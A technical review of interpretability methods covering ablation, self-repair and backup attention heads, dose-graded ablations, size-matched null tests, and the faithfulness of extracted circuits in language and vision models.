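Methods can also agree because they miss the same components. When the corrupted prompt used swapped names, noising and denoising ranked heads on the IOI task nearly the same way, but none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising. One of them, head 5.5, had ranked second when the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names. Very similar prompts make the results more consistent partly by hiding components whose activity barely differs between the prompts.

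### Learning from a disagreement

Since the two interventions measure different things, a researcher can use one to find a route and the other to find out what that route carries. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) did this with 10-layer transformers trained to take a number N, a base B and a position D, and find the digit at position D when N is written in base B. For example, the digit of 255 at position 0 in base 16 is 15. The networks were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training.

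One way to find the digit is to divide N by B to the power D, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. The networks seemed to do this, because a simple linear readout could recover the result of the first division from the activity at the token for D. Darade and Thorat then stopped the output positions from attending to that token. Accuracy fell to 32%, so this attention was important, but the ablation couldn't show whether it carried the result of the division or just the digit position.

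They settled this by patching the route with activity from donor prompts that differed in only one respect. If the route carried the result of the division, changing N or B should have changed the answer. Donors with a different N or B changed no answers, whereas donors with a different D produced the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The route therefore carried the digit position, even though the activity at that token also contained the result of the division. A researcher who had patched only from donors with a different N or B would have concluded that the route did nothing.

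## What has been shown when other components seem to compensate?

If a researcher ablates a component and the output barely changes, the component may be unimportant, or other components may have made up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Self-repair does not always break subtractivity, the assumption that the surviving parts of a damaged system work as they did before, even though it may seem to. In some of the best-measured cases, the surviving components follow the same rule as before, and the ablation has only removed something they were already opposing.

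### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The backup name mover heads that Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit are the best-known example. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much these heads make up for. On their prompts, the three name movers directly added 2.52 to the logit difference, yet removing all three lowered it only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contributions of the other heads had changed:

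| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups compensated for 1.11 of the loss, but the other 133 heads compensated for slightly more, 1.17. Those 133 include the negative name movers, which normally lower the logits of names. Part of the compensation may therefore have come from heads that stopped lowering those logits, rather than heads that started to help.

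Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and could encourage it to develop backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer.

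Late MLP layers also changed after an ablation, lowering the logit of the model's preferred token less than they normally did. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues found this puzzling, because such damage never occurs in normal use and a repair system would seem to waste parameters. They suggested that training might occasionally break components by accident and so reward robustness, but described this as conjecture.

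### Self-repair on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

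Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's whole contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

They identified one cause that doesn't require any other component to change its output. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor shrinks and every remaining contribution grows. If no later component reads the head's output, and the divisor is S before the ablation and S′ after it, the logit changes by

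(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′, the ratio of the normalisation divisor before ablation to the divisor after, is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.30 and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, although they treat the figure as a rough indication. The effect is largely an artefact of the intervention. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the residual stream's norm most, or holding the divisor fixed.

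Another part of self-repair has been traced to neurons in later MLP layers that subtract some of what a head adds. If a head adds x to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this subtraction. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer offset at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. But the responsible neurons differed between prompts, which makes them hard to describe as a fixed backup system.

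Rushing and Nanda also considered a more general explanation, that each layer improves the current prediction and does whatever part of the task remains. The backup name movers fit this explanation. They sometimes copy names in ordinary text, and they begin to do so on the IOI task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. However, induction heads and previous token heads didn't seem to have substitutes.

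### When no single lesion has an effect

McGrath and colleagues used a simple model to show that two quite different systems can both hide the effect of an ablation. Suppose component A adds 1 to the output. In a redundant system, component B adds 1 only when A is missing. In a system with a counterweight, B always subtracts whatever A adds. The outputs are:

| Components left intact | Redundant system | System with a counterweight |
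|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A alone doesn't change the output of either system. In the redundant system, ablating B alone doesn't change it either, so a researcher who tested one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though ablating both drops the output to 0. In the other system, ablating B raises the output from 0 to 1, which shows that B was acting as a counterweight.

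Neuroscientists have found similar patterns in brains. In the Sprague effect, damage to the visual cortex on one side impairs vision, and further damage to the opposite superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, partly restores it. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, cite such cases and an earlier argument by Young and colleagues that both single and double dissociations can mislead. A deficit after one lesion may mean only that the damaged region contributes to a larger system. They argue that, strictly speaking, researchers can infer each region's contribution only by testing every combination of intact and damaged regions.

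They summarise such tests with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Imagine adding the components to an empty system one at a time and recording how much each one changes the output. Component i's Shapley value is its average change over all n! possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(earlier components and i) − v(earlier components)],

where v is the output when only the listed components are intact. In the redundant system, A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is ½. The same is true of B. In the system with a counterweight, A's value is also ½, but B's is −½, because B changes nothing if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second.

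Shapley values therefore reveal contributions that single lesions miss, but they don't show how the components work together. Two components that each add ½ independently would have the same values as the redundant pair. Distinguishing these systems requires the output for each combination of components or a measure of interaction.

The number of combinations also doubles with each added component. Zavaglia and colleagues studied 148 stroke patients and divided each side of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations per side. They had at most 77 patients for either side, so they trained a statistical model to predict the missing scores. A model that only adds up the effects of damage to each region can't detect a redundant pair.

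Researchers can test any combination of a neural network's components, but the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone have about 67 million combinations. They can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of component orderings. If they already suspect that certain components have backups, they can ask a narrower question that takes far fewer tests.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues start with a primary set of components, such as the three name movers, and look for others that become more important when that set is gone. They ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary set. If S is the primary set, u is a candidate and z is the list of logits after ablating the components in the subscript, the score is

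score(u) = 𝓔(z_S − z_(S and u)) − 𝓔(z_none − z_u).

Here 𝓔 measures the size of a change in the logits, and is twice the effectiveness measure that Turner and colleagues used for virtual weights. A component with the same effect in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. Scoring the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus the run on the intact model.

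The score is positive for a redundant backup, whose effect grows from zero when A is removed, and negative for the counterweight in the table above, because removing B has a large effect when A is present and none when A is gone. The method therefore finds components that start to matter after an ablation but gives a low rank to those that only stop subtracting from the output, though both can soften the ablation's effect.

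On the IOI circuit, a randomly chosen backup had a 94.1% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen other head. The best gradient-based attribution method that Gong and colleagues applied to the intact model reached 66.5%, and measuring effects only after the removal reached 75.8%. The top of the ranking was less accurate, as only four of the eight known backups ranked in the top eight and about six in the top 20. Some of the other high-ranking heads may be backups too. When Gong and colleagues searched for dormant name movers without removing anything, they found two that aren't on the original list but behave like backups.

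The ranking depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to match the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused, and the figure fell to about 40%, below chance. It rose to 98.3% when they held the normalisation fixed, so the normalisation's shrinking divisor doesn't explain these backups.

They also removed the name movers while holding the eight highest-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead. The selected heads' response to the removal had therefore been supporting the model's answer.

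The IOI circuit isn't a demanding test, because simpler methods also find its backups. Ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output tracks that of the name movers scored 93% without any ablation. Ranking them by how much they attend to the correct name from the end of the sentence scored 96%. But the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation were better substitutes for the known backups than the heads that tracked the name movers. Removing them along with the name movers changed the model's output in much the same way as removing the known backups did.

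Evidence from other tasks is weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, Gong and colleagues compared the scores with how much each head contributed to the repair on new prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12.

### Ablations as doses

Removing a component completely shows how others behave before and after, but not what happens in between. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore changed the component's activity by degrees. They used pairs of statements that differ in a single fact, one true and one false. If a component's activity is a on one statement and a′ on the other, with midpoint m, they define the dose λ by setting the activity to

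m − (λ/2)(a′ − a).

At a dose of +1, the activity is normal. At 0, it is halfway between its values for the two statements, so it no longer indicates which one the model is reading. At −1, it has its normal value for the opposite statement.

Any ablation amounts to some dose, though researchers rarely know which. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false version. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past the value for the false one. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +2, which exaggerates the signal that the statement is false. Setting the neuron to its average of 4 gives a dose of 0 for this pair, but the same average can be an extreme dose for a pair on which the neuron's two values are close. In the experiments, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

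Ahmad and colleagues suggest that earlier measurements of self-repair look noisy because the doses were uncontrolled. This is plausible for resample ablation, since a replacement drawn at random from true and false statements gives a dose near either +1 or −1. But Rushing and Nanda found noisy self-repair on ordinary text, where a token has no natural opposite, and Ahmad and colleagues didn't test their explanation there.

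### A law for compensation

In their main experiment, Ahmad and colleagues asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. The models came from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families and had 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the pairs of statements it judged correctly on both counts, which left 478 to 598 pairs. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the verdict. Swapping the core's activity between the two statements of a pair reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 53% to 57%.

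Next they measured how later components responded. They set the core to a chosen dose, and then replaced a later component's activity with its activity on the opposite statement, where they had set the core to the same dose. The resulting drop in the model's preference for the right answer is the component's contribution, E. A positive E means that the component supports the right answer, and a negative E means that it opposes it. Between doses of +1 and −1, the contributions roughly followed the law

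E = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is how strongly and in which direction the component passes on the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a relay if γ is positive and a counterweight if it is negative.

One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral, for example, has an own value of −0.393 and a γ of −0.398:

| Dose | Contribution according to the law |
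|---|---|
| +1 (intact model) | −0.79 |
| 0 (core's signal removed) | −0.39 |
| −1 (core's signal reversed) | 0.01 |

This neuron follows the same rule at every dose, and it opposed the right answer all along. Removing the core's signal raises its contribution by 0.40, which would look like compensation to someone who had only ablated the core. If most self-repair works like this, the puzzle that McGrath and colleagues raised largely disappears, because training never had to prepare the model for missing parts. We would only need to explain why components oppose each other in an intact model. One reason may be that opposition prevents overconfidence that training would penalize, as Wang and colleagues suggested for the negative name movers.

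Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The same kind of response appeared in versions of the four models without instruction tuning (the later training that teaches a model to follow requests), so instruction tuning didn't create it.

### What a straight line can show

A straight line is evidence against a backup that switches on abruptly. The table compares two invented components, one that responds in proportion to the dose and one that switches on once the core's signal is weak enough. The numbers are increases in contribution compared with the intact model:

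| Dose | Proportional response | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| +½ | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| −½ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A single ablation at a dose of −1 can't distinguish the two components. Fitting a line to the responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and checking that its slope isn't zero can't distinguish them either, because both components pass. The count of 68 out of 81 is based on a check of this kind, so it doesn't by itself show that the responses were linear.

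The intermediate doses, +½ and −½, are more informative. For the switch, a line fitted to the other three doses predicts an increase of 0.33 at +½, where the true increase is zero. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines in the same way and used them to predict the contributions at both intermediate doses. The predictions explained from 65% of the variation (in Mistral) to 91% (in Llama), and were typically wrong by about 9% of the component's full range.

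That is good evidence against a sudden jump in the average response. It doesn't establish an exactly straight line, since a curve through the same three points predicted the held-out doses with about a sixth of the squared error. Because the measurements are averages over hundreds of pairs, they could fall close to a straight line even if a component switched on abruptly for each pair, at a different dose each time. Plotting the response for individual pairs would show whether this happens.

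A linear response to weakening a component can't rule out a backup that takes over gradually. Gong and colleagues weakened the three name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much the logit difference fell when they removed a known backup. The average fall was 0.047 in the intact model and rose to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 as the name movers were weakened. These increases are almost equal, but the backups supported the correct name throughout.

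The Mistral results include a similar case, a neuron in layer 24 with an own value of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 when the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight because its slope is negative. It could be described as opposing the core in the intact model, where its contribution from other sources hides the opposition, or equally as a spare that takes over in proportion to the damage. To tell whether a component was already opposing the answer, researchers need its contribution in the intact model as well as its slope. Of the neurons in layers 24 and 31, only the one in layer 31 was clearly doing so.

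The law also holds only over a limited range of doses. Once the dose goes past −1, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 components stay on their lines. Many ordinary ablations, including the zero ablation above, fall outside this range.

Ahmad and colleagues selected the components because their output weights raise or lower the logits of words related to truth and falsity, such as "lie" and "correct". Components with less readable outputs may behave differently, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

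Their claim that self-repair has a single explanation is therefore too strong. They show that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the change in three neurons they examined closely. But they swapped activity instead of deleting it. Swapping needn't shorten the residual stream, so their result doesn't contradict the larger effect Rushing and Nanda found. They also accept that some components may contribute nothing until an ablation activates them.

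### Counterweights in the IOI circuit

The IOI task provided a more independent test of the law because Ahmad and colleagues took the list of heads from earlier research. They used two name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, as the core and gradually swapped their activity between sentences with the two names exchanged. Of the ten heads in the circuit that come late enough to respond, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes.

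Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had the steepest slope, at −0.886. The next steepest was −0.127, for a backup. Removing the name movers thus seems to weaken a head that normally suppresses names, which may explain much of the compensation that Gong and colleagues measured outside the eight backups.

Another negative name mover, head 11.10, had a curved response. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was responding to head 10.7 as well as to the core. When they also controlled the dose of head 10.7, a straight line explained 97% of the variation in head 11.10's response, up from 41%. A curve can therefore come from a chain of proportional responses and needn't indicate a switch.

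The result for the seven heads is less secure than it looks. When Ahmad and colleagues refitted the lines without the measurements from the intact model, two of the late heads no longer had reliable slopes, while one head from before the core, whose activity the swap can't affect, now had a reliable slope. Two known backups, heads 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded in either direction. The experiment also left the third name mover, head 10.0, free to respond, so it didn't exactly repeat the knockout that first revealed the backups.

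## What should a claimed circuit be compared with?

Suppose a researcher ablates ten attention heads and a model's accuracy falls by 5 percentage points. If ablating almost any ten heads would do the same, the drop isn't evidence for a circuit. Researchers therefore need to compare the drop with the damage from similar ablations elsewhere in the network. They also need to know how good a circuit their search would find if the model had no mechanism for the task.

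### What makes a comparison fair

The comparison set should have as many components as the claimed circuit, because removing more of a network usually does more damage. Removing the set should also disturb the network's activity about as much as removing the circuit does, since some components write much larger vectors to the residual stream than others. The components should be at similar depths too, because a disturbance in an early layer passes through more layers that can amplify or compensate for it.

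Researchers also have to measure a circuit's effect on data they didn't use to choose it. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affected some task, and measurement error was normally distributed. The largest measured effect would still typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above zero, but the same head's measured effect would average zero on new prompts.

### Disturbances of equal size

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested whether the damage from an ablation depends on what a component computes or only on the size and location of the disturbance. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers, which process a sequence by updating a running state. Its smallest version has six attention blocks and six Mamba blocks, and correctly classifies 82.2% of 50,000 test images.

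They mean-ablated one block at a time, using averages over 256 images. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.49 percentage points for attention blocks and 0.18 for Mamba blocks. Ablating the attention block L2B4 did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 1.13 points. The standard interpretation would be that L2B4 is the most important block and that attention matters more than Mamba.

For comparison, they shuffled the disturbance's channels and added the result to the network. Suppose an ablation changes four channels by 3, 0, −1 and 0. A shuffled version might change them by 0, −1, 0 and 3. Both changes have the same length, about 3.16, but the shuffled one no longer corresponds to what the block computed. If later layers read only the first channel, the ablation changes their input by 3, while the shuffled version doesn't change it.

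Kousar and Zia used ten different shuffles for each block. Some of the results, in percentage points of accuracy lost, were:

| Block | Type | Ablation | Shuffled disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2B4 | Attention | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| L2B5 | Attention | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| L2B1 | Mamba | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| L3B3 | Attention | 0.23 | 0.04 |

L3B3 was the only one of the 12 blocks whose ablation did significantly more damage than the shuffled version of that ablation. Averaged over all the blocks, the two differed by 0.016 points. L2B4's high rank therefore reflects a large disturbance at a sensitive place, and isn't evidence that its computation is especially important. The sensitive places were mostly attention blocks, but in each stage of the network all the Mamba blocks come before the attention blocks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a block's type from that of its depth.

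The same test did find differences in two image transformers without Mamba layers, in seven of DeiT-Small's 12 blocks and eight of Swin-T's 12. But ablating a block also did much more damage in those models, an average of 2.10 points in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T, compared with 0.34 in MambaVision. The share of the damage that depended on content was about the same in MambaVision (20%) as in Swin-T (24%), and far smaller than in DeiT-Small (91%). So MambaVision is unusual mainly because ablating any one block does so little damage.

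A shuffled disturbance can produce an intervention artefact. In DeiT-Small's first layer, it reduced performance by 10.1 points, while the real ablation reduced it by only 1.4, possibly because shuffling moved large values into channels that are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore also flipped the signs of randomly chosen channels, which keeps each channel's magnitude. In MambaVision, sign flipping gave nearly the same result as shuffling.

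The content of the blocks mattered much more when several were removed together. Ablating all six attention blocks lowered the score by 20.6 points, nearly seven times the sum of the losses from ablating each one separately. Shuffled disturbances to the same six blocks lowered it by 7.8 points, even when the blocks in each stage shared the same shuffle to keep their disturbances aligned. For the six Mamba blocks, ablation lowered the score by 3.9 points and shuffled disturbances lowered it by 1.8.

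This comparison tests for one intervention artefact, damage that any disturbance of the same size in the same place would cause. It can't rule out interference, because interference also depends on direction. In the pentagon of five features, ablating the inactive feature 1 lowers the reading of feature 3 by 0.655. Disturbances of the same length in random directions don't change that reading on average. The ablation would pass the test, although feature 3 doesn't depend on feature 1.

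### Tests against random circuits

Researchers can also compare a whole circuit with random circuits of the same size. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this comparison into formal statistical tests. By their criteria, a circuit should reproduce the model's performance, contain all the information critical to the task, and be as small as possible. In one example, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is less faithful than 90% of random circuits.

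Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the circuit beats more than 10% of random circuits. A stricter test uses the null hypothesis that it beats at most 90% of them. If that were true, the circuit would have at most a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of beating 29 out of 29 random circuits, so that result would be enough to reject the hypothesis at the usual 5% level.

Even outperforming random circuits is weak evidence if a search algorithm chose the circuit from a huge number of candidates, because the random circuits were not optimised for the task. It would be fairer to run the same search where no mechanism exists and compare the circuits it finds. Testing the chosen circuit on new data guards against a lucky fit to the original prompts, but it doesn't rule out a combination of components that reliably produces the right answer in a way the full model never does.

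### Many circuits for one task

More than one circuit can pass all these tests. If either of two components is enough to supply the answer, the network has at least three perfect circuits: the first component, the second, and both together. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively through small networks trained on Boolean functions. Makou and colleagues report that this search found several error-free circuits, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

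Méloux and colleagues also found in 2025 that gradient-based attribution scores vary greatly between inputs. A circuit chosen from one sample of prompts may therefore include some connections that a different sample would not have selected.

Makou and colleagues studied circuits in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from an earlier sequence, for example by completing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occurred in the training data, and added a mixed control condition. They used ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections when doing so barely changes the output, to extract three circuits per condition from each model, 75 in all.

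The circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. In four of the five models, the circuits for rarer words were larger. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands.

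To find out whether this reflected different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions. They then added the connections that set one band's circuit apart and measured how much accuracy improved, in percentage points:

| Model | On the same band | On other conditions | Equal number of random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.8 |
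| Pythia-410m | 45.0 | 43.4 | 2.4 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 75.6 | 73.3 | 1.0 |

If the added connections had belonged to a mechanism for one band, they should have helped much less on the others. The differences between circuits seem to come mainly from the search, which had to choose among connections that could substitute for each other. Three extractions from the same band in the largest model shared only 21–27% of their connections. Yet across the five models, circuits did almost as well on the data used to extract another circuit from the same band as on their own data.

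Not all the circuits are interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the smaller size of the circuits for common words. These smaller circuits may be less complete versions of the same mechanism, but if so, the connections they lack matter for rarer words.

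A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have found a real one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue told the network to copy a word from the prompt, and another told it to recall a memorised pairing. In six networks, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated extractions under one rule. The connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The two rules differ much more than we would expect frequency bands to, so the method could still miss a subtle difference.

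The comparison also depends on what the researcher leaves intact. If a circuit contains one connection from a head, many studies keep all of that head's outgoing connections when they test the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, testing the connections common to all conditions this way gave an accuracy 85 percentage points higher than keeping only those connections. The higher score therefore greatly overstated how well the selected connections worked on their own.

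Repeating the extraction helps identify connections that were selected by chance, and Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that appear in most extractions. Repetition is much less useful against interference, because every extraction uses the same model weights and an interference weight could appear in every circuit. Retraining the model from a different seed would be more informative, because when Olah and colleagues retrained toy networks, the useful connections usually remained while the interference weights changed.

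### Reproducing mistakes

An average score can also hide a circuit's failure to explain a model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared circuits with the full model separately on prompts it got right and prompts it got wrong. On the IOI task, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test sentences. They tested the original circuit of 26 heads and circuits from three automated methods, all with mean ablation:

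| Circuit | Same answer when GPT-2 is right | Same answer when GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |

Overall agreement with GPT-2 is a poor test of a circuit on this task because GPT-2 rarely makes mistakes. The original circuit gives the same answer as GPT-2 on about 98.8% of all prompts, but a program that always chose the correct name would agree on 99.1% without containing any of GPT-2's mechanism.

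Circuits don't always reproduce correct answers better than errors. In a four-layer network that completes Python documentation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers. Some of the gap can also come from comparing easy prompts with hard ones, since a model's answer tends to beat the alternatives by a smaller margin when it is wrong. On a set of science questions, a circuit from Llama 3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. When Zhang and colleagues included only correct answers with similarly small margins, the match on correct answers fell to 46.7%. On the IOI task, however, the gap remained after this correction.

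They then searched for heads to add back to the original IOI circuit, each at a particular position in the sentence. After choosing 63 additions, they tested them on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that GPT-2 got wrong. The share of GPT-2's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with a matched structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, and biasing the circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%. The improvement therefore wasn't just due to a larger circuit or a greater tendency to make mistakes.

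Many of the 137 additional errors that the extended circuit reproduced depended on the object in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information the circuit had taken from the object with information from the word "snack", which restored the correct name in 107 cases. In many of those 107 cases, the object affected the S-inhibition heads, which normally turn attention away from the repeated name.

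We might expect interference to look like this, because what someone gives usually doesn't determine who receives it. The influence could also come from a learned association that helps on ordinary text but fails here. Removing the influence and measuring the loss on ordinary text would help distinguish these possibilities.

Checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors is useful because interference can cause errors. A circuit that contains only useful connections may correctly describe how a model solves a task and still miss why it sometimes fails. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence against a claim that the circuit explains all of the model's behaviour on the task, but weaker evidence against a claim that it explains the model's successes. The test alone can't identify interference, since errors also come from incomplete or mistaken mechanisms. It also doesn't rule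 out artefacts of the intervention. With resample ablation instead of mean ablation, the original circuit reproduced 40.6% of the model's errors but only 91.2% of its correct answers.

### Models with known or simpler circuits

Researchers can check an explanation directly if they know how a network works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a network with a known Boolean circuit to test cross-layer transcoders, which supply the replacement features in many attribution graphs. If a network computes B from A and then C from B, a transcoder that can write to several layers may learn to predict C directly from A, which reproduces the network's behaviour but leaves out the intermediate step. Networks compiled from code also have known circuits, but they largely lack the interactions that complicate ablations in trained language models.

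Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead tried to make trained models simpler. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, mean-ablating everything else. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits that performed equally well in ordinary models with the same training loss.

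One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

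Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with nothing ablated. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. A correct prediction about how the intact model handles new inputs is better evidence than a low loss after pruning, because neither the ablations nor a lucky choice of circuit can make such a prediction come true.

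Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that a great advantage of weight-sparse models is that they have no interference weights. This is true if each neuron or channel represents a single feature. But Gao and colleagues found that some nodes still took part in several tasks, so sparse weights probably reduce interference without eliminating it. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

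### Small, readable and unfaithful

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated this work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On most tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and the circuits looked understandable. But the search could also find circuits for behaviour the model didn't have.

In one real task, the model had to continue a sentence about a boy with "he" and one about a girl with "she". A circuit of about 10 nodes could do this. Drori then changed the required words to "is" for boys and "when" for girls. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that typically gave the required word a probability above 95%. This comparison shows what the search itself can produce, which a comparison with random circuits doesn't. The circuit for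 the made-up rule was larger, so size was still informative, but a small circuit with low loss wasn't enough to show that the model used the mechanism.

Some nodes also changed roles when the search removed the rest of the network. One attention head focused on the person's name in the full model but attended equally to every word in the pruned circuit, where it worked only because the remaining nodes were active almost exclusively on names. Another node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one. These changes are intervention artefacts, and comparing each node's activity before and after pruning is a direct way to find them.

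The choice of circuit could also depend on chance. In a simplified version of the IOI task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Of 100 searches with different random seeds, 77 reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model gave it 81% on average. Testing the circuits on more sentences of the original kind would not have revealed this mistake.

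Normalisation can make a pruned circuit look stronger than it is, because the remaining contributions grow when the residual stream shrinks. The same effect contributes to self-repair. When Drori held the normalisation at its original scale, the search needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. Fixing the scale improved performance on the new sentences in one model but worsened it in another, so normalisation wasn't the only problem.

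Gao and colleagues argued that mean ablation should harm a circuit much more often than it helps. That is reasonable for an arbitrary ablation, but a search can find the rare combinations that help. They checked that deleting their circuits from the full model ruined its performance. This shows that the model depends on those nodes, but not that the nodes do the same job in the full model as in the pruned circuit. They also acknowledge that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that requires the circuit to keep working when supposedly irrelevant nodes take values from any other input.

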